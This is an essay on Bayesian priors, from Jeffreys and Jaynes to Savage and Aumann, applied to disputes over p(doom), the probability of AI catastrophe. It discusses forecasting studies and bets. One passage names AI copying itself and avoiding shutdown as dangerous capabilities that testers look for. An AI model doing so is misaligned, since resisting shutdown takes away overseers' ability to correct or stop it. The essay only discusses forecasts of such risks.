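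Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist at Cambridge, proposed a rule that deals with the problem of scales. A uniform prior over a coin's bias p gives a probability of 1/2 that p is below 0.5, but a uniform prior over p², the chance of two heads in a row, gives 1/4. Jeffreys's rule weights each value by the square root of the Fisher information, a measure of how well the data distinguish that value from its neighbours, and the result is the same on either scale. For a fixed number of tosses, the prior is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), and after 7 heads in 10 it gives a probability of 7.5/11, or about 0.68, that the next toss is heads.

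However, the Fisher information depends on the design of the experiment. If the person had planned to stop at the seventh head, and that head came on the tenth toss, the rule would give a different prior and a probability of 7/10.5, or about 0.67. The difference is small, but it is odd for an opinion about a coin to depend on when someone plans to stop tossing it.

The American physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed a rule that also uses partial information. Among all the distributions that fit what a person knows, it selects the one with the greatest entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. Suppose we know only that a die averages 4.5 in the long run, instead of the usual 3.5. The rule makes each face about 1.45 times as probable as the next lower one, so the probabilities from one to six are roughly 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.17, 0.24 and 0.35. If we know nothing about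 the average, they are all 1/6. But someone has to list the possibilities first, and for the urn, maximum entropy gives 1/3 or 1/2 depending on the list, as indifference does. Williamson (2005) counts this dependence on language among the challenges that objective Bayesianism faces.

Jon Williamson's version of objective Bayesianism adds two norms to coherence. Calibration requires people to match their credences to the relevant frequencies they know, and equivocation requires them to choose, from the credences that remain, those with the greatest entropy. Someone who knows only that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.6 and 0.8 should therefore have a credence of 0.6 in heads, the permitted value closest to one half. Calibration also rules out expecting tails after heads once someone knows that the coin lands heads 70% of the time. Williamson's version seems the most attractive of the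 objectivist proposals, although people must still judge which frequencies are relevant.

Equivocation is harder to defend. Williamson argues that anyone who follows de Finetti in scoring credences for accuracy should naturally want to minimize the worst expected penalty. In the example, a credence of 0.6 has its worst expected penalty, 0.24 on de Finetti's scoring rule, if the chance is 0.6. At that chance, a credence of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.25. Elliot replies that de Finetti used expected penalties to show why people should report the credences they have, whereas Williamson uses them to choose the credences. Elliot seems right, because a credence of 0.7 has a lower expected penalty than 0.6 whenever the chance is above 0.65, and a person may reasonably think that likely. Preparing for the worst case is cautious, but nothing said so far shows that reason requires caution.

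### Default priors in statistics

Among statisticians the dispute is mostly about working methods. In 2006 the journal *Bayesian Analysis* published James Berger's defence of objective methods beside Michael Goldstein's defence of subjective ones. Berger wants the best available default for each kind of problem, and a convention where no default is clearly best. He does not claim that reason dictates a single prior, and in *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis* (Berger 2004) he calls a completely coherent objective method "not attainable".

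Berger's main example came from a psychiatrist, Douglas Mossman, who needed to estimate the probability that a patient with a positive test has a disease. This probability depends on how common the disease is and on how often the test is positive in people with and without it. Doctors know these three rates only from samples. Berger put a Jeffreys prior on each rate, updated it on the data, and drew 10,000 sets of values to obtain a 95% interval for the probability, a method Mossman could run in a spreadsheet. In simulations with samples of 20, the intervals missed the true value 5.6%, 4.7% and 5.2% of the time in three test cases, close to the intended 5%. A standard method based on log odds missed 3.1%, 0.2% and 4.4% of the time.

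Berger had less success with experts' own priors. In a study of vehicle fuel efficiency with about 3,000 unknown quantities, his team questioned statistically trained engineers about the quantities that had almost no data. The engineers were at first far too confident, and different engineers' priors almost never overlapped. He also observed that most of the scientists in a drug trial work for the company that makes the drug, so regulators are reluctant to rely on their opinions.

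These are good reasons to use default priors, but they do not show that anyone with a different prior is unreasonable. A method that is right 95% of the time in repeated use may still be a poor guide for a doctor who knows something unusual about the patient. Berger himself considers subjective analysis indispensable, and agrees that statisticians' choice of model usually affects the answer much more than their choice of prior.

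The commentators disagreed about how much was at stake. O'Hagan (2006), in *Science, subjectivity and software*, called objective Bayesian methods a "dangerous heresy", though he said his language was deliberately dramatic. Kass (2006), in *Kinds of Bayesians*, thought that Berger and Goldstein would very likely reach similar conclusions from the same data. Berger (2006), in *Rejoinder*, found little to disagree with in Goldstein's paper but warned that Goldstein was taking a more extreme position than he perhaps believed. Gelman and Hennig (2015), in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, would prefer to drop the labels "subjective" and "objective" and ask whether an analysis is transparent, impartial and open to other perspectives. They also point out that stating a prior makes a researcher's starting point visible.

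### Whether evidence brings people together

Personalists often reply that people's priors hardly matter once there is enough evidence. Savage proved a result of this kind for a person who considers a finite list of hypotheses and gives the true one a probability above zero. The person makes a series of observations. Given any one hypothesis, the observations are independent and all have the same known distribution, which differs from one hypothesis to another. With enough observations, the person is almost certain to end up with a probability close to 1 for the true hypothesis.

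The proof works by adding logarithms. Each observation multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, and so adds the logarithm of that ratio to the logarithm of the odds. Savage showed that the average addition favours the true hypothesis. For example, suppose a coin's bias is either 0.7 or 0.5. If it is 0.7, each toss adds on average

0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.082

After 70 heads in 100 tosses, the overall likelihood ratio is about 3,700. Someone who began at even odds now has odds of 3,700 to 1 in favour of 0.7, and someone who began at 1,000 to 1 against it has odds of 3.7 to 1 in favour. Another 70 heads in 100 tosses would raise the second person's odds to about 14,000 to 1.

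After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the uniform prior and the prior for a coin from the bank, which statisticians call Beta(50, 50), both lead to estimates near 0.7 for the probability of heads. The Beta(50, 50) prior has the same effect as 100 earlier tosses, half of them heads, and the 1,000 new tosses outweigh those.

But a person could just as coherently start with the equivalent of two million earlier tosses. After 700 heads in 1,000, this person would still put the probability of heads at 0.5001. More tosses would eventually change their mind, but the theorem puts no limit on how many that would take. Savage conceded that, for any programme of observations fixed in advance, some pairs of opinions cannot be expected to end up close together, even though neither is extreme in any precise sense. According to Berkovitz, de Finetti likewise expected agreement only where people's priors are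 "sufficiently gentle or diffuse". And because a prior of zero can never rise, no evidence will change the mind of the person who is certain that a sentence rules the universe.

For their credences to converge, people must also agree about the likelihoods. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the man who expects tails after heads has a credence of 301/1,002, or about 0.30, in another head. He and the person with the uniform prior both started at 0.5, but their credences moved apart on the same evidence because they disagree about how probable each result is given the ones before it.

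He would be easy to persuade if he were less sure how the coin works. Suppose he gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the hypothesis that it is an ordinary coin with an unknown bias, and has a uniform prior over that bias. A run of ten heads has a probability of 1/11 on that hypothesis and 1/39,916,800 on his own. The likelihood ratio is about 3.6 million, so after ten heads his odds should be about 3,600 to 1 in favour of an ordinary coin.

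Being open-minded does not always help, though. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.9 that the coin will behave normally for 1,000 tosses and then reverse its bias. The reversal hypothesis and the ordinary one give the first 1,000 results the same probability, so her credence in the reversal stays at 0.9 however the coin lands. If it lands heads 700 times, her credence in heads on the next toss is about 0.34. Someone who started with a credence of one in a million in the reversal would have a credence of about 0.70 in heads. Savage's theorem does not apply to those 1,000 tosses, because it requires the hypotheses to give the observations different probabilities. The two people disagree about the next toss only because they started with different priors.

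## Personal priors in rationalist debate and AI-risk estimates

Many people who state their opinions as percentages picked up the habit from the rationalist community, which formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog posts and the forum LessWrong, founded in 2009. De Finetti would have recognised much of their practice, such as putting numbers on their beliefs and offering bets to anyone who disagrees. In his 2008 post "Probability is in the Mind", Yudkowsky argues that someone who knows a coin is biased, but not which way, should still give heads a probability of one half, because the uncertainty is in the person, not in the coin.

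Rationalists also check their calibration. A well-calibrated person is right about 70% of the time on claims to which they give a probability of 0.7. Coherence does not ensure good calibration. The statistician Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that a coherent forecaster who learns each result before making the next forecast must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run, but that certainty can be misplaced. For example, a coherent forecaster who expects tails after heads is certain of being well calibrated in the long run, however badly the forecasts do.

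Yudkowsky disagrees with de Finetti about priors. He learned much of his Bayesianism from Jaynes, and he argues that although probabilities exist only in minds, a mind that reasons well is not free to choose them.

### Simplicity and shared priors

If there is a right prior, rationalists usually look for it in the work of Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician who published his proposal in 1964. He treated hypotheses as computer programs that print sequences of observations. A program p that is ℓ(p) bits long has a weight of 2 to the power −ℓ(p), so each extra bit halves it. The prior probability that the observations begin with the string x is

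M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum covers the programs whose output begins with x, leaving out any that merely extend a shorter one in the sum. This is the chance that a computer fed with random bits will print something beginning with x.

The prior gives some weight to every pattern that a computer could generate, so it never rules out a computable hypothesis. But no algorithm can calculate M, and the length of a program depends on the programming language. Switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, which enough data will outweigh. With limited data the choice of language matters a great deal, since 20 bits change a weight by a factor of about a million. Nobody has written "AI will kill everyone" as a program in any language, so anyone who calls the hypothesis simple is relying on personal judgment. Simplicity also would not exclude the man who expects tails after heads, because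 his formula is the uniform prior's formula with heads and tails exchanged and is just as short.

Rationalists also appeal to a theorem that the economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976. If two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for a proposition are common knowledge, the posteriors are equal. (Something is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that they both know it, and so on.) Suppose Ann's posterior is a and Bob's is b, and let M now stand for everything that is common knowledge between them. Given M, Ann might have learned any of several things, but each must lead her to a, or Bob could not be sure of her posterior. Her credence given M alone is an average of these posteriors, so it is also a. By the same reasoning, Bob's credence given M is b. Since they share a prior, their credences given M are the same, so a equals b.

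A personalist can accept the proof but deny that it applies, because coherence and conditionalization don't require Ann and Bob to share a prior. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* also calls the assumption of a common prior problematic, and adds that it may be hard to make honest estimates common knowledge.

The economist Robin Hanson tried to close this gap in a 2006 paper, "Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes". Suppose Ann's prior for an AI catastrophe is 90% and Bob's is 1%, and Ann attributes the difference to inborn temperament. She thinks they could just as easily have been born with each other's priors, whether or not AI is dangerous. Hanson requires her prior to match what she would believe if she reasoned from a standpoint before she had it and then learned who received which prior. From that standpoint, learning that she got the high one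 gives her no evidence about AI, so she should have the same credence whichever prior she received. That is impossible if one is 90% and the other 1%. She can keep her prior only if she thinks that whatever produced it was a better guide to the truth than whatever produced Bob's.

This requirement goes beyond coherence, because Ann never occupied the earlier standpoint and the credences she would have had there are just another prior. Hanson's argument still has force, since people who think their estimate comes from a gloomy temperament have a reason to change it, even if no bookmaker could exploit them.

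### What disputes about p(doom) are about

P(doom) is a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, though definitions and time limits vary. Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) describes the term as suddenly mainstream and quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, whose figure is above 10%. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* lists figures from 0 for the investor Marc Andreessen to at least 95% for Yudkowsky.

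People can disagree this much without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose Ann and Bob both see evidence that is twice as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Bob's odds go from 1:99 to 2:99, a probability of about 2%, and Ann's go from 9:1 to 18:1, about 95%. Bob would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 to reach even odds.

Whether real disputes work like this is partly an empirical question. In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and all the concerned participants were experts in the field. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the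 project and the median concerned participant 31. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
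| Any of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208. The participants searched for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring the groups' estimates closer. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair's estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

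The groups differed in what they counted as evidence as well as in their priors. Misunderstanding does not explain much of the disagreement, because they could summarise each other's arguments well. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps, though demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would have made them more concerned. The concerned group started from the many species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived. There was little overlap between the questions that mattered most to each group.

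Disagreements over AI-risk estimates are largely about likelihoods. A strict personalist counts a person's likelihoods as part of their prior, because the prior is a joint distribution over hypotheses and possible evidence. So "we just have different priors" is true of almost any such dispute and explains very little. It is more useful to identify the conditional credences on which people differ.

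Personalism also gives little guidance on how to respond to arguments, which made up most of what the participants exchanged. Savage's ideal person already sees every consequence of their beliefs and so never learns from an argument. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to something they had observed, the growing attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

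Newer surveys separate some of these disagreements by asking conditional questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert gave an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 a probability of 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who accepted both figures and considered only those two scenarios would put the probability at 3.6% if they thought rapid progress 20% likely, and 7.6% if they thought it 70% likely.

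Experts and superforecasters have also moved closer on the importance of AI. Panelists rated its likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, then rated it again nine months later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, which roughly halved the gap. Savage would have hoped for this convergence on a question where evidence keeps arriving.

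### Whether anyone can justify a figure

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, don't mind people forming such credences privately but object to governments acting on them, because a state that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept. An inductive estimate would need a reference class, a set of similar past events whose frequency can be used to estimate the probability of the new one, and they think no past events are similar enough. A deductive estimate would need a reliable model, like the one that lets astronomers extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones. Without either, forecasters have only subjective judgment, and in a 2022 tournament the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

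In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff estimated a prior inductively, using reference classes for extinction caused by superhuman AI. The average for species that die out when a more capable one arrives was 6.7%, compared with 0.005% for recognised threats to humanity such as asteroids and supernovae. The prior for extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how the classes were combined.

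He also looked at past inventions that had seemed threatening. None caused extinction, so the estimate depends heavily on the prior, as he acknowledges. He used the Jeffreys prior for a proportion. After 50 harmless inventions, this prior gives the next one a probability of 0.5/51, or about 1%, of causing extinction. A uniform prior gives 1/52, almost twice as much.

Critics call this sort of exercise "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep answering with a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that we at least learn which comparison a high or low figure relies on. I think that is right, but it means reference classes help us examine personal judgment, not replace it.

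Some critics argue from within Bayesianism that evidence cannot settle the matter. If a theory that predicts catastrophe and one that predicts safety both fit everything observed so far, the likelihood ratio between them is 1 and the priors never wash out. The coin that might reverse its bias after 1,000 tosses poses the same problem. One objection is that an unprecedented event can still be predictable. Astronomers on a planet that nothing had ever hit could work out what an approaching body the size of the Moon would do. The critics answer that those astronomers agree about the mechanism, whereas people arguing about AI do not. That difference is real, but assuming a ratio of exactly 1 seems too pessimistic. In the 2023 study, the question about dangerous capabilities mattered to both groups, though the answer was unlikely to bring them much closer together.

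Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a forecaster's record can substitute for a justification. They imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that each would need to make around a trillion forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score. But that assumes the two forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, about a hundred thousand would be enough, and only the thousand or so with a true probability below 1% would affect the comparison. It is harder to find a thousand rare events similar enough to extinction by AI that skill at forecasting them would carry over to forecasting extinction.

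Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked shorter-term forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Todd had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

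These results are a reason to discount the sceptics' forecasts about speed. They are much weaker evidence about what happens once powerful AI exists. Both groups in the 2023 study already thought such AI likely by 2100. Nardo (2026) observes in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who predicted AI capabilities well did much worse on politics and culture, which now increasingly shape the outcome. AI systems that make forecasts may not solve the problem either. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that nobody knows how far this success extends to unusual ones.

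The usual reply to these doubts is that people have to decide anyway. A government that does nothing about AI risk is also acting on a view of how large that risk is. The mathematician Timothy Gowers reasons this way in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), saying that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The Cosmos Institute answers that governments prepare for pandemics without an agreed probability of the next one, by funding several approaches and preferring measures they can reverse. That is sensible, but someone still has to decide how much to spend, and a rough credence will influence that decision whether or not anyone writes it down.

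### Bets that nobody can collect

De Finetti gave probabilities only to events that people could verify, since otherwise there is no way to settle a bet. Extinction is an awkward case because people alive in 2100 could confirm that it had not happened, but if it had, nobody would be left to confirm it or collect on a bet.

Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan avoided this problem in a January 2017 bet by agreeing that the person betting on doom would be paid first. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date.

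The bet is really a loan that Yudkowsky need not repay if the world ends. If money can earn a return of r a year above inflation, the credence in doom at which the bet is fair satisfies

100 × (1 + r)¹³ = 200 × (1 − p)

If the $100 would have earned nothing elsewhere, p is 50%. At a return of 2% a year it is about 35%, and at 5% it is about 6%. So Caplan's acceptance might show only that his credence was below 50%, or that it was below 6%, depending on what else he could have done with the money. He also had to trust Yudkowsky to pay 13 years later. Yudkowsky said he hoped to use Caplan's record of winning bets to help save the world, which is the kind of ulterior motive that made de Finetti distrust betting prices.

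Scoring rules are also hard to apply to p(doom). The Cosmos Institute asks what outcome could show that a p(doom) of 30% was wrong. No single outcome refutes a 30% forecast of rain either, but we can score many such forecasts together. Extinction would leave no one to score the forecasts, so they can only be scored if we survive. In that case, a forecaster who said 1% will score better than one who said 30%, even if 30% was the better judgment on the evidence they had.

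### Vague credences

Savage knew he could not state his own credences precisely. He considered assigning probabilities to the credences he might hold, but thought this would lead to an endless hierarchy, with further uncertainty about each level.

Many philosophers and statisticians instead represent a vague opinion by a set of probabilities. Someone might say that their p(doom) is between 1% and 25%, and update every member of the set by conditionalization. If the same policy is best under every member, the vagueness does no harm. One sceptic in the 2023 study said that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same response. But smaller questions, such as whether a project reduces the risk by 0.1%, may have different answers under different members, and then the person needs a further rule for choosing. Updating also leaves very wide sets unchanged. If a set contains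 every probability strictly between 0 and 1, doubling the odds of each member gives the same set.

Assigning probabilities still requires a list of possible events. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main weakness of current AI risk analysis is that analysts have not thought of many of the possible catastrophes.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends asking experts to rate the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe separately from the strength of the evidence against one. Suppose someone has seen three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank. Lohn's "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6, the share of faces known to have one, and its "Plausibility" is 4/6, the share that might. The gap between them measures ignorance. Lohn puts the probability at 1/3 by assuming that stars are as common on the hidden faces as on the visible ones.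 A personalist could just as well treat the faces like tosses of a coin of unknown bias, with a uniform prior on the bias, which gives 11/30, or about 0.37.

Assessing the evidence for and against a claim separately can show where a disagreement lies. Lohn calculates probability as the evidence in favour divided by the total evidence for and against. The 2023 sceptics' initial 0.1% could then mean 0.0005 in favour and 0.4995 against, and the concerned group's 25% could mean 0.0005 in favour and 0.0015 against. The two groups would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe.

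Combining experts' estimates is more troublesome, as Lohn acknowledges. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. Dempster's rule, a standard method for combining such evidence, gives a combined Belief of 0.32 if the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, but 0.042 if they represent confidence that there will be no catastrophe. Bayes' rule also gives 0.042 if both experts started at even odds, since each must then have seen evidence against catastrophe. But if both started at 1%, they must have seen strong evidence for it, and combining that evidence gives about 81%.
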